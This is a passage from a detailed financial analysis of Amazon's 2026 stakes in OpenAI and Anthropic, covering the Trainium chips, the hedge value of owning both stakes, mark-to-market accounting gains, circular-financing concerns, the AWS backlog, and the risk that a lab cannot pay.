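Digital Today noted that several of OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft, had also put money into Anthropic. This makes Amazon's position less unusual, but it doesn't resolve Amazon's conflict of interest.

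### Do the two labs prove that Trainium works?

Jassy also told CNBC in February that the two largest AI labs were now "significantly betting on Trainium." Their endorsement matters because switching from Nvidia is risky for other companies, which may have to rewrite software and won't know in advance how well it will run.

Amazon has a lot to gain if other buyers follow. Jassy wrote in April that, at scale, Trainium would save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and add several percentage points to operating margins on running models, compared with using other companies' chips. He said Trainium2 does about 30% more work per dollar than comparable chips, and Trainium3 another 30% to 40% more. These are Amazon's own figures, and the advantage over Nvidia will vary with the task and the chip used for comparison.

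Anthropic already trains Claude on Trainium, which is good evidence that the chip can train a leading model. OpenAI's choice of Trainium is weaker evidence for now, because its capacity will not start coming online until 2027. Both labs also received billions of dollars from Amazon. Jassy insisted that OpenAI would not use Trainium unless it was compelling, but a cautious buyer might wonder whether OpenAI would have chosen the chip without the investment.

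Companies without such a large investment from Amazon are more convincing examples. In July, Jassy named Uber, Pinterest and several startups among Trainium's users but didn't say how much they used it. By October, customers' spending commitments for Trainium and Graviton had risen more than 20-fold in a year, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). That total presumably includes the OpenAI and Anthropic contracts, so it doesn't show how many other companies have followed them.

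Amazon may get a clearer answer when it sells Trainium outside its own data centres. Jassy called this "quite possible" in April, said in July that there was a real chance of it, and said in October that Amazon intended to do it by the end of 2027. Companies that run their own data centres could then compare Trainium directly with Nvidia's chips without moving their work to AWS.

### Will Amazon earn a good return?

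Amazon's investment in Anthropic has already produced large paper gains. Amazon reported pre-tax gains of $16.8 billion from it in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). The second-quarter gain was $53.4 billion, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), nearly twice the $27.5 billion Amazon earned from its operations.

This shows that Amazon can make money by investing in a frontier lab, but it invested in OpenAI at a much later stage. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Anthropic stake was worth about 7.6 times what it had paid. For the OpenAI stake to do as well, OpenAI would have to be worth about $6.4 trillion, and more if it issued new shares. Jassy promised only a good return, which would require a much smaller increase. By August, however, OpenAI's reported valuation was only slightly above the $840 billion at which Amazon had invested.

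Jassy is confident because OpenAI and Anthropic are growing so fast. In May, he told CNBC that both reportedly had more than $30 billion in annualised revenue, which he called "mind-blowing" for companies so young. He expected both to be among several AI companies that succeed. Amazon also profits from the computing it sells to OpenAI, so it could do reasonably well even if its OpenAI shares did not, provided OpenAI could pay its bills. In his shareholder letter, Jassy cited OpenAI's commitment of more than $100 billion as an example of why Amazon was not spending $200 billion "on a hunch."

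### How Jassy's account changed during 2026

Jassy argued for customer choice all year, but he gradually shifted his emphasis from OpenAI toward Bedrock. In February he mostly talked about OpenAI as a future winner. By May he was comparing AI models with databases and chips, where he said customers had also wanted a choice.

He came closest to describing a hedge in the April letter, where he recommended pursuing "parallel paths" when a company doesn't know which will work. His examples were Amazon's delivery and grocery businesses, where it had tried several approaches at once. He repeated the idea in May, just before discussing how heavily Amazon was investing in AI, but did not apply it to the stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

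In July, the J.P. Morgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked whether Amazon needed a leading model of its own. Jassy said Amazon could be "wildly successful" without one but was building one to have more control over costs, what the model was trained to do well, and how quickly it improved. He expected at least half a dozen comparable models within a few years. "They'll all be in Bedrock, one of them will be ours," he said, according to VectorShift.

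By October, he was predicting that six to eight models would each be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two or three years. He also expected many customers to use several in the same application. To show that early leaders don't always stay ahead, he mentioned TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI models. Many people had expected it to dominate, but its competitor PyTorch became much bigger. The example is a good reason not to depend on today's best lab, but it gives less support to his claim that customers will use many models at once, because it describes one product overtaking another.

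The October prediction is also hard to reconcile with his February one. If customers can choose among eight models that do nearly everything they need, the labs will have to compete on price. That would help AWS's customers and probably Bedrock, but it could reduce the profits OpenAI needs to justify its valuation. Jassy could reply that the market will be large enough for several companies to prosper. Cloud computing is an encouraging precedent, since AWS earned $45.6 billion in operating profit in 2025 despite competition from Microsoft and Google.

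Amazon's own model plans also make Garman's promise about unfair advantages more important. A frontier model from Amazon would compete with the OpenAI and Anthropic models that AWS sells, often for the same customers.

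## The analysts' case: a hedge bought late

Jassy described the OpenAI investment as a bet on a likely winner, but some writers who follow the industry saw it as insurance. Three days after the announcement, M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, called large technology companies' stakes in AI labs "clear hedges" on their own AI work. He thought the companies were also trying to counter similar deals by their competitors.

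The first part of this argument fits Amazon well. Roytburg wrote in December 2025 that Amazon had struggled to become a first-tier player in generative AI. If its Nova models fall further behind, customers will use Claude or OpenAI's models instead, which would raise the value of Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

But Amazon's stake in Anthropic already gave it that protection. A second stake helps mainly against a different risk, that Anthropic falls behind too. While Amazon and OpenAI were still negotiating, the economics blog Noahpinion pointed out that early leaders often lose. Yahoo did not end up dominating the internet, and BlackBerry, Motorola and Nokia lost the smartphone market. The blog was warning about OpenAI, but nobody could be sure in February 2026 that Anthropic would last either.

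Siegler's point about competitors also applies. Microsoft had backed both labs before Amazon did.

### What Amazon paid for arriving late

Om Malik, a technology writer and investor, accepted that Amazon needed to catch up but thought it had paid far too much. In *Amazon & The Cost of (AI) Lateness*, published on the day of the announcement, Malik (2026) compared what each investor had paid per percentage point of a lab. Microsoft had invested about $13.8 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and owned 27% before the new round, or about $500 million a point. Amazon would pay $50 billion for roughly 6%, or $8.3 billion a point, about 16 times as much.

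Malik made the same comparison with Anthropic. He estimated from Amazon's filings that its $8 billion had bought 7.8% of the company, or about $1 billion per percentage point. Siegler thought estimates of around 8% were wrong because they were inferred from Amazon's reported gains without accounting for the complications of its convertible notes. He used a May 2025 filing in which Amazon valued its whole stake, including the notes, at $13.8 billion. Anthropic was then worth $61.5 billion, which implied a stake of 22.4%.

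| Investor and lab | Amount invested | Estimated stake | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $13.8 billion | 27% | $0.5 billion |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $50 billion | 6% | $8.3 billion |
| Amazon in Anthropic, using Malik's stake | $8 billion | 7.8% | $1.0 billion |
| Amazon in Anthropic, using Siegler's stake | $8 billion | 22.4% | $0.4 billion |
| Google in Anthropic | $3 billion | 14% | $0.2 billion |

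Anthropic's prospectus later supported Siegler. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6% after the public offering, or 23.6% if all its notes converted. Those figures include $10 billion of shares that Amazon bought in spring 2026, but at the prices of the time that purchase was too small to explain the difference. By Siegler's figure, Amazon paid about 23 times as much per percentage point for OpenAI as for Anthropic, not the eight times Malik calculated. The correction makes OpenAI look even more expensive, but it also weakens Malik's broader claim that Amazon was slow to invest in AI, because it shows that Amazon bought into Anthropic early and at a low price.

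The price of a percentage point is the company's valuation divided by a hundred, so Malik's 16-fold difference mostly reflects how much more valuable OpenAI had become since Microsoft first invested. In 2019, OpenAI was a research lab without a popular product, and Microsoft could have lost its money. Whether Amazon overpaid depends on OpenAI's future value, which can't be inferred from the price Microsoft paid.

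Some of the delay was also outside Amazon's control, because Microsoft kept its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing until October 28, 2025. The value of Microsoft's stake that day implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. Four months later, Amazon invested at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, which was 46% higher. That increase is a fairer estimate of what Amazon lost by waiting after a fuller partnership became possible.

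Malik also complained that Amazon got so little for its money. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, a share of its revenue and control over access to its API. Amazon had none of these, so Malik concluded it was getting "bupkis." That was a reasonable reading of the February terms, but some of it is now out of date because the April agreement that opened other clouds to OpenAI's products also changed Microsoft's remaining rights. According to the technology newsletter Stratechery, which reproduced the terms, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

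Stratechery argued that Microsoft's exclusive rights gave Azure a real advantage but hindered OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a major shareholder. Amazon might have faced the same problem with exclusive rights, because keeping OpenAI off other clouds would have made Amazon's stake in OpenAI less valuable.

### Would OpenAI be a good customer?

Charles Fitzgerald and Anshel Sag disagreed about the value of an OpenAI deal two months before Amazon signed one. Fitzgerald, who used to work for Microsoft, told Roytburg that the investment then under discussion was "a fake deal", or more politely "a framework." He said that OpenAI did not have the money to pay for its $38 billion contract with AWS, and that the real deal would be much smaller than the headline figure.

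He also thought Amazon was buying into the wrong part of the business, because he expected AWS to handle mostly training. Running ChatGPT for its users was steadier and more profitable, and he said Microsoft still had a firm hold on that work. OpenAI, meanwhile, could use Amazon to demand better terms from Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle.

Sag agreed that investing in a customer increased Amazon's risk, but he thought Amazon would gain a guaranteed customer and an endorsement of its chips. "ChatGPT is still seen as the Kleenex of AI," he said. He conceded that Amazon's chips might not match Nvidia's latest on raw performance, but they were available when Nvidia's were scarce.

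A December 2025 commentary in UnHerd made a similar case for Inferentia, an older Amazon chip designed to answer users' queries. A top-end Nvidia chip costs about $4 an hour to run, which becomes expensive when a service receives hundreds of millions of queries a day. Amazon could win much of that business with a cheaper chip, even if it isn't the best, and could use OpenAI's name to sell it.

Sag's argument has grown stronger since then. OpenAI has committed to using Trainium, and AWS now runs OpenAI's models for customers through Bedrock, which gives it some of the business Fitzgerald expected Microsoft to keep.

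Fitzgerald's doubt about payment is harder to settle. He proposed checking after two years, in December 2027, how much of the headline amount had become AWS revenue. Amazon reported that AWS sales grew 39% in the third quarter of 2026, to an annual rate of $184 billion, but did not report how much came from OpenAI. If OpenAI spread its $38 billion evenly over seven years, it would pay about $5.4 billion a year, or 3% of AWS's current sales. Spreading the $100 billion contract evenly too would bring the share to nearly 10%. The loss of that revenue would be noticeable, but most of AWS's business would not depend on it.

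### Testing the hedge with four outcomes

To see which risks the OpenAI stake protects Amazon against, suppose Amazon owns $75 billion of Anthropic and buys $50 billion of OpenAI. That is close to its real position in spring 2026, since Fortune (2026) reported from Amazon's April filing that its Anthropic stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper.

Suppose also that when one lab wins, its value doubles and the other's falls by 60%. If both do well, each gains 50%. If demand for AI falls, each loses 60%. These percentages are illustrative. The last column of the table shows what would happen if Amazon had kept the $50 billion in cash.

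| Outcome | Anthropic stake | OpenAI stake | Both stakes | Anthropic stake and cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wins | −$45 billion | +$50 billion | +$5 billion | −$45 billion |
| Anthropic wins | +$75 billion | −$30 billion | +$45 billion | +$75 billion |
| Both grow | +$37.5 billion | +$25 billion | +$62.5 billion | +$37.5 billion |
| Demand for AI falls | −$45 billion | −$30 billion | −$75 billion | −$45 billion |

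If Amazon held only its Anthropic stake, it would be $120 billion better off if Anthropic won than if OpenAI did. With both stakes, the difference is only $40 billion, and Amazon makes money either way. The OpenAI stake hedges against choosing the wrong lab, but if demand for AI falls, it increases Amazon's loss from $45 billion to $75 billion.

The second stake is a useful hedge if one lab takes most of the market, but it is mostly a larger bet on AI if several labs succeed or struggle together. In October, Jassy forecast that six to eight models would soon handle nearly all workloads, which suggests the latter. If he is right, Amazon had less need to protect itself against choosing the wrong lab.

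The example also leaves out Amazon's cloud business. If one lab failed, it might be unable to pay for all the computing it had promised to buy, but the other would probably need more, so having both as customers helps AWS. If demand fell everywhere, Amazon would lose money on both stakes while also paying for data centres it couldn't fill. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), writing for the financial information company S&P Global, noted in August that Amazon had raised its planned capital spending for the year to about $220 billion. That is more than three times the $68 billion it has invested in the two labs, so the stakes are a smaller risk than the data centres, but they increase Amazon's exposure to a fall in demand.

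Anthropic's shares fell modestly along with other technology stocks in the company's first weeks of public trading. They were down to $73.85 in late November, 11% below the offering price, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). OpenAI has no public share price, so investors couldn't see whether it would have fallen too.

### How Amazon reports a gain without selling

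Amazon has reported very large profits from Anthropic without selling any shares. A private company's shares have no daily market price, so Amazon normally keeps them on its books at their last known value. When the private company sells similar shares to new investors, Amazon has to use the new price to revalue its own.

Suppose Amazon holds shares worth $1 billion in a lab, and new investors then pay two and a half times the old price. Amazon values its shares at $2.5 billion and reports a gain of $1.5 billion before tax. The new investors' money goes to the lab, and Amazon receives none of it. The gain would disappear if the share price returned to its old level in a later round.

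Amazon counts gains on its convertible notes as profit only when the notes convert to shares, so a conversion can add several years of gains to its profit at once, even if the lab's value hasn't changed that day.

| Quarter | Reported pre-tax gain | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $9.5 billion | $17.4 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $23.9 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $53.4 billion, mainly from Anthropic | $27.5 billion |
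| Third quarter of 2026 | No Anthropic gain reported separately | $28.1 billion |

The second-quarter figure covers all of Amazon's other non-operating income, so the gain on Anthropic alone was somewhat different. The main cause of the gain was probably the funding round that Anthropic closed on May 28 at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic was worth $32 billion at the end of March, according to Fortune, and $92.5 billion at the end of June, according to the investment platform INDmoney. Excluding the $10 billion of new shares Amazon bought in between, the stock's value rose by $50.5 billion.

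Amazon's cash flow statement shows that little of this income was cash. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the quarter, then subtracted $53.4 billion of non-operating income when calculating how much cash its business had produced. Sapariya and colleagues advised readers to consider this when judging how far Amazon's earnings per share beat forecasts.

Amazon did not report a separate gain on either lab in the third quarter. Net income fell slightly from a year earlier, to $20.7 billion, mainly because the earlier quarter had included the $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic, according to Amazon. Net income was also well below operating profit, so a large new investment gain was unlikely. This is probably because Anthropic had closed its last private round in May and did not go public until November.

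Lichtenberg reported that Amazon gained $62.9 billion on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic. That is less than the combined figures for the first two quarters, probably because those figures include other kinds of income.

The offering will make Amazon's profits less predictable. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, a fall in their price during a quarter is likely to reduce Amazon's reported profit for that quarter, even if Amazon's own business does well.

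### What the two stakes are worth

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on November 19. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion expected earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the stock closed its first day just above $97, even though US share indexes had reached seven-month lows. By December 3, it had closed at $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

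Amazon held 1.94 billion Anthropic shares after the offering, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $161 billion at $83 each. That is less than 14.6% of $1.5 trillion, apparently because the higher valuation includes shares Anthropic has not yet issued, such as those promised to employees.

Amazon also has notes that it has not converted. It can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12% of Anthropic, a limit it could have waived for the offering but did not. If Amazon converted everything, it would own about 3.48 billion shares. The notes are valuable because Amazon bought them so early. They convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the offering price, each dollar Amazon lent on those terms was worth about $40 or $16, respectively.

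| Anthropic share price | Shares Amazon holds | Shares and all notes |
|---|---|---|
| $73.85, the late November low | $143 billion | $257 billion |
| $83.00, the offering price | $161 billion | $289 billion |
| $119.68, early December | $232 billion | $416 billion |

Including the notes, Amazon's $18 billion investment was worth about 16 times that amount at the offering price. The shares it already held alone gained about $89 billion between the November low and the December close, more than Amazon has invested in both labs combined.

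These estimates ignore tax and assume that Amazon could sell at the market price. Amazon's existing holding is larger than the 1.127 billion shares that Anthropic sold in the offering (Anthropic, 2026), so selling it all quickly would probably push the price down sharply. *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* (Liverance, 2026) reports that Amazon has said it is keeping its shares.

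The OpenAI stake is harder to value. In October, OpenAI was seeking up to $30 billion at a reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion, and people familiar with the plan described the money as a bridge to a public offering (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). By early November, it had reportedly raised $11 billion at that valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

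If Amazon still owns about 5.9% of OpenAI, its $50 billion stake is now worth about $73 billion. If it owns 5%, as the Financial Times reported, the stake is worth about $62 billion. Amazon has therefore made a paper gain of about 24% to 46% in less than a year.

### Did Amazon overpay for OpenAI?

The new valuation is evidence against the claim that Amazon overpaid in February, because other investors have since accepted a much higher price. But the evidence is limited, because new investors in a private company often negotiate special rights, such as being repaid first, and the valuation can then overstate what the older shares are worth. OpenAI had also sold less than 1% of itself at the new price. A public offering would test that price with far more investors.

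Anthropic has so far been the better investment, even at February prices. If Amazon could have put the $50 billion into Anthropic's funding round that month, the shares would have been worth roughly $170 billion at the offering price, after allowing for the new shares Anthropic sold in between. But Amazon could not have invested that much, because Anthropic raised only $30 billion in the round. Judging the hedge only by its outcome is also unfair, because in February OpenAI was worth more than twice as much as Anthropic, and Amazon had good reason to worry that OpenAI might win.

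Anthropic's success has made the OpenAI stake a much weaker hedge. In spring, the two stakes were of similar size, and if OpenAI's value had doubled, Amazon's gain would have more than covered a 60% fall in Anthropic's. A 60% fall from the offering price would cost Amazon about $173 billion, including the notes. OpenAI's value would have to more than triple, to about $4.2 trillion, to offset that loss. Amazon would still own part of whichever company won and sell its models, but its portfolio now depends mainly on Anthropic.

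The share prices also can't show whether Amazon needed to invest $50 billion to get OpenAI's models and its chip business. If a smaller investment would have secured both, Amazon took on more risk than necessary, even if it eventually makes money on the shares. If OpenAI would have refused less, part of Amazon's return is the extra AWS business, which Amazon does not report separately.

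## Is Amazon financing its own sales?

Amazon has been accused of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that buys the supplier's products. Amazon pays a lab for shares, the lab pays AWS for computing, and AWS reports growth that Amazon helped to fund. Sorkin asked Jassy and Altman about the accusation in the interview CNBC (2026) broadcast on February 27.

Amazon's investments in its own customers can be a problem even if every sale is real. Suppose Amazon buys $1 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends all the money on AWS. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS made about 39 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales. At that margin, it would report $1 billion of revenue and about $390 million of operating profit. Amazon would have spent about $610 million providing the computing and would own $1 billion of shares, in effect paying for the shares with computing.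 If the shares became worthless, Amazon would have lost the $610 million, but AWS would already have reported the growth.

Amazon's accounting makes it hard to see whether the company is financing its own sales. If AWS gave the lab a $1 billion discount, AWS's revenue and profit would fall by that amount. If Amazon bought $1 billion of the lab's shares instead, the lab would have just as much extra cash, but Amazon would record the purchase as an investment and AWS's costs wouldn't change. AWS's operating margin rose from about 35% to 39% in the year to the third quarter, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, praised it for combining faster growth with strong margins. The margins suggest that AWS charges more for computing than it spends to provide it, but not that its customers could have paid without Amazon's money.

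### How much Amazon's money could cover

While both of its AWS contracts are running, OpenAI will pay an average of $17.9 billion a year. The $50 billion it received from Amazon would cover 36% of the contracts' total value, or almost three years of payments.

Amazon's $18 billion investment in Anthropic would cover 16% of the lab's minimum commitment, or about 20 months of payments. The $15 billion that Anthropic can still draw would raise the share to 30%.

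| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment so far | $50 billion | $18 billion |
| Commitment to AWS | $138 billion | At least $110 billion |
| Average yearly spending | $17.9 billion | $11 billion |
| Share that Amazon's investment could cover | 36% | 16% |
| Share including money Anthropic can still draw | 36% | 30% |
| Years of average spending covered, including that money | 2.8 | 3.0 |

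Even if Anthropic draws all the money available from Amazon, the two labs will have to find at least $165 billion elsewhere, so Amazon is not funding most of the promised spending. But its money could cover nearly all of the spending in the first three years, when investors are trying to work out whether demand for AI will last.

These percentages are upper limits, because nobody outside the labs knows which dollars went to AWS. Suppose a lab receives $50 billion from Amazon, $60 billion from other investors and $40 billion from customers, then pays AWS $18 billion. A critic could say Amazon paid the whole bill, and the lab could say its customers did. Dividing the bill in proportion to what each source contributed would attribute $6 billion to Amazon, but that is only a convention.

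A more useful question is whether the lab would have bought the computing without Amazon's investment. OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract in November 2025, when Amazon owned none of its shares, so it wanted some of AWS's capacity anyway. It signed the $100 billion contract on the same day as the investment, so it is much harder to tell whether that purchase depended on Amazon's money.

Anthropic's April deal ties Amazon's investment to its sales even more directly. Each time Amazon delivers computing capacity, AWS can charge Anthropic more, and Anthropic can get more money from Amazon to pay the bill.

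### Are outside customers paying?

Altman told Sorkin that he understood the concern and that the deals make sense only if new revenue comes into the industry. He agreed that the money would just be going in a circle if people weren't willing to pay for AI services. He described the investments as "financial engineering" to pay for infrastructure before the revenue arrives.

The charge is partly true, since Amazon's money does help OpenAI buy computing before its customers have paid for it. But we can test the arrangement by looking at how much OpenAI and Anthropic earn from everyone other than Amazon.

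Anthropic has done well on this test. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay based on usage. Anthropic had another $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter. Amazon invested $10 billion in Anthropic during those nine months, less than a third of Anthropic's revenue.

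Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Its revenue covered that spending, but not all its other costs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the quarter's $567 million operating loss, which followed a $974 million profit in the second quarter, to extra computing that Anthropic bought on short contracts.

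Anthropic has also spent little of its investors' money. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Anthropic therefore did not need this year's $10 billion from Amazon to pay AWS.

However, not all of Anthropic's revenue is available to pay its bills. When a customer buys Claude through AWS, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and AWS's share as a marketing expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Amazon's own developers also use Claude, so some of the revenue may come from Amazon itself, though neither company has published how much.

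The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites an October 8 Financial Times report that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. A figure of about $70 billion had been circulating because investors had added sales through cloud partners to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's.

Revenue of $50 billion would cover OpenAI's average payments to AWS almost three times over. But most of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments are to other suppliers, and it was still raising money in autumn 2026. As a private company, it does not have to disclose how much cash it is using. The accusation of circular financing is therefore more serious for OpenAI than for Anthropic, and Amazon has invested nearly three times as much in OpenAI.

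### Is Trainium cheap enough to explain the purchase?

Jassy told Sorkin he saw OpenAI's purchase and Amazon's investment as separate decisions. He argued that OpenAI would not use Trainium if it weren't compelling, and that 30% to 40% better price performance is "a big deal" at OpenAI's scale.

The 30% to 40% figure could mean that Trainium does that much more work per dollar, so a job that costs $100 on another chip would cost $71 to $77. But in the same interview, Altman described Trainium as 30% to 40% less expensive, which would lower the cost to $60 to $70. Even with the smaller saving, if OpenAI spent its whole $100 billion contract on Trainium, the same work on other chips would cost $130 billion to $140 billion.

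No public, independent test appears to confirm the figure, and Jassy did not say which task or competing chip he had in mind. Amazon also claimed 30% to 40% better price performance in its July results, but for Graviton, its general-purpose processor. In October, Amazon said customers using Graviton and Trainium had saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter, according to 鲍. This is also Amazon's own estimate, and it combines the two chips.

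Buyers' behavior provides some indirect evidence. Quartz reported that customers had already reserved nearly all of the Trainium3 chips due in 2026. This shows strong demand, but when chips are scarce, customers may take whatever they can get. Anthropic, which has years of experience with Trainium, has promised Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, more than it has promised Amazon over a longer period. That would be odd if Trainium were much cheaper than Google's chips for all of Anthropic's work, although Anthropic also has good reasons to avoid depending on one supplier.

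Jassy's answer gives a plausible reason for OpenAI to want Trainium, but OpenAI could get good value from the chips and still buy them with Amazon's money. His answer also doesn't apply to OpenAI's $38 billion contract, which is for Nvidia chips.

### How much of AWS's growth comes from the labs?

AWS's growth accelerated from 24% in the last quarter of 2025 to 28% in the first quarter of 2026, 37% in the second and 39% in the third. Amazon does not report how much the two labs contributed, but its second-quarter results allow a rough estimate.

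In July, Amazon said that AWS's AI business had passed $25 billion in annualised revenue and had at least doubled in a year, which means it had added roughly $12.5 billion to $25 billion. AWS as a whole had grown by about $45 billion in a year, to $169 billion, so AI accounted for roughly 28% to 55% of the growth. Amazon probably includes payments from OpenAI and Anthropic in its AI business. If so, the two labs accounted for a smaller share of the growth, because many other customers also buy AI services from AWS.

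OpenAI won't start using its Trainium capacity until 2027, so the $100 billion contract explains little of AWS's growth so far. Most of the growth that critics worry about is still to come and is recorded in AWS's backlog, the value of the work that customers have contracted for but AWS has not yet delivered.

| End of quarter | AWS backlog | Increase | New lab contract in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
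| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $244 billion | | OpenAI, $38 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $364 billion | $120 billion | OpenAI, $100 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $496 billion | $132 billion | Anthropic, at least $110 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $578 billion | $82 billion | OpenAI, amount not published |

OpenAI's new contract made up more than 80% of the first-quarter increase in AWS's backlog, according to a press report quoted by Parekh in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*. Anthropic's contract was similarly important in the second quarter, when the backlog reached $496 billion (Chen, 2026, *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*).

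The known contracts add up to $248 billion, or 43% of the September backlog. The true share is probably a little lower because the labs have already used some of the capacity, unless OpenAI's latest agreement was large. According to Voloskovets, Citi estimated OpenAI's share at 16% before the February deal and considered Amazon better protected than Microsoft and Oracle. The two labs now account for about as much of Amazon's backlog as OpenAI did of Microsoft's in early 2026.

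But the backlog excluding the known lab contracts has grown too, from about $206 billion at the end of 2025 to $330 billion in September, an increase of 60%. Some of that increase may come from OpenAI's latest agreement, but AWS also signed new agreements with Meta, Salesforce, Verizon and many others in the period. Amazon's cloud business could have grown without the labs, but Amazon would have much less reason to build so quickly.

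### Building before the money arrives

Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025. The company planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and raised that to $220 billion in July, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). 鲍 reports that Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter and expects the annual total to rise significantly in 2027.

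This has used up all the cash Amazon's business generates. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its spending on property and equipment.

| Twelve months to | Free cash flow |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | +$14.8 billion |
| June 2026 | −$7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | −$42.4 billion |

This outflow excludes the $61.4 billion Amazon paid to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic in the year to September 2026. Including it brings the total to about $104 billion. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion that year, so it isn't short of money, but it still raised $67 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026.

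Jassy told Sorkin that the pattern was familiar from AWS's early years. Amazon buys land, power and chips 18 to 24 months before it can earn anything from them, so the faster AWS grows, the more cash it uses. A data centre can last 30 to 40 years, but the chips inside will need replacing much sooner, so Amazon will have far less time to earn back their cost.

Because Amazon has to build so early, Jassy relies on promises such as OpenAI's to justify the spending. If OpenAI could make that promise only because Amazon was investing in it, the contract is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. Anthropic's contract is better evidence, because its customers are already paying enough to cover its computing costs.

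Investors are worried about the cost. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on October 29, even though AWS had just reported its fastest growth in nearly five years. Amazon had also missed profit forecasts and given a cautious outlook for holiday sales, so AI spending was not the only reason for the fall. Jassy responded that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

### What happens if a lab can't pay?

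Anthropic can cancel its contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it has to pay the difference, according to Sean. These terms protect AWS well if Anthropic wants less computing, but not if it runs out of money.

Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments. Many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports, and in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales, a tenth of what it owes AWS alone. Anthropic is trying to persuade businesses to sign multi-year contracts by offering lower prices, but it acknowledged in its prospectus that it must grow quickly to meet its own commitments.

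Anthropic's compute commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion in revenue over a year. It also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before its public offering, so it is very unlikely to miss payments soon. It could miss them later if its growth stops while its bills keep rising.

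Doubts about OpenAI began earlier. In February, Advisor Perspectives (2026) warned that the industry's "circular deals" could become "circular failures" and noted that no other AI company had promised to buy as much computing as OpenAI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just said "There was never a commitment" about a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.

When the lower estimate of OpenAI's revenue appeared on October 8, shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 8%, Oracle's fell 6% and Nvidia's fell 3%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI's business had not changed that day. Other news may have contributed, but the falls suggest that investors consider OpenAI's suppliers vulnerable.

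If only one lab failed, AWS could probably rent that lab's capacity to the other lab or to someone else. *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (Evans, 2026) argues that people who worry about a bubble ignore how many other customers the cloud companies have. Nvidia chips would be easier to rent out again than Trainium chips, because switching to Trainium takes work.

The failure of both labs would be much worse, partly because it would probably mean that demand for AI had fallen and other customers were cutting back too. At their average contracted rates, the labs would pay AWS $28.9 billion a year, or 16% of its current annual sales. The effect on profit would be proportionally larger because AWS would still have to pay for the buildings and chips. If it saved nothing on costs and found no replacement customers, it would lose about 41% of its current annual operating profit of $71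 billion. This estimate is deliberately harsh, and AWS will be less exposed if the rest of its business grows as fast as Jassy expects.

Anthropic also depends on Amazon, as PitchBook (2026) observed before Anthropic went public. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors and its most important sales partners, so if either withdrew, Anthropic would lose both funding and revenue.

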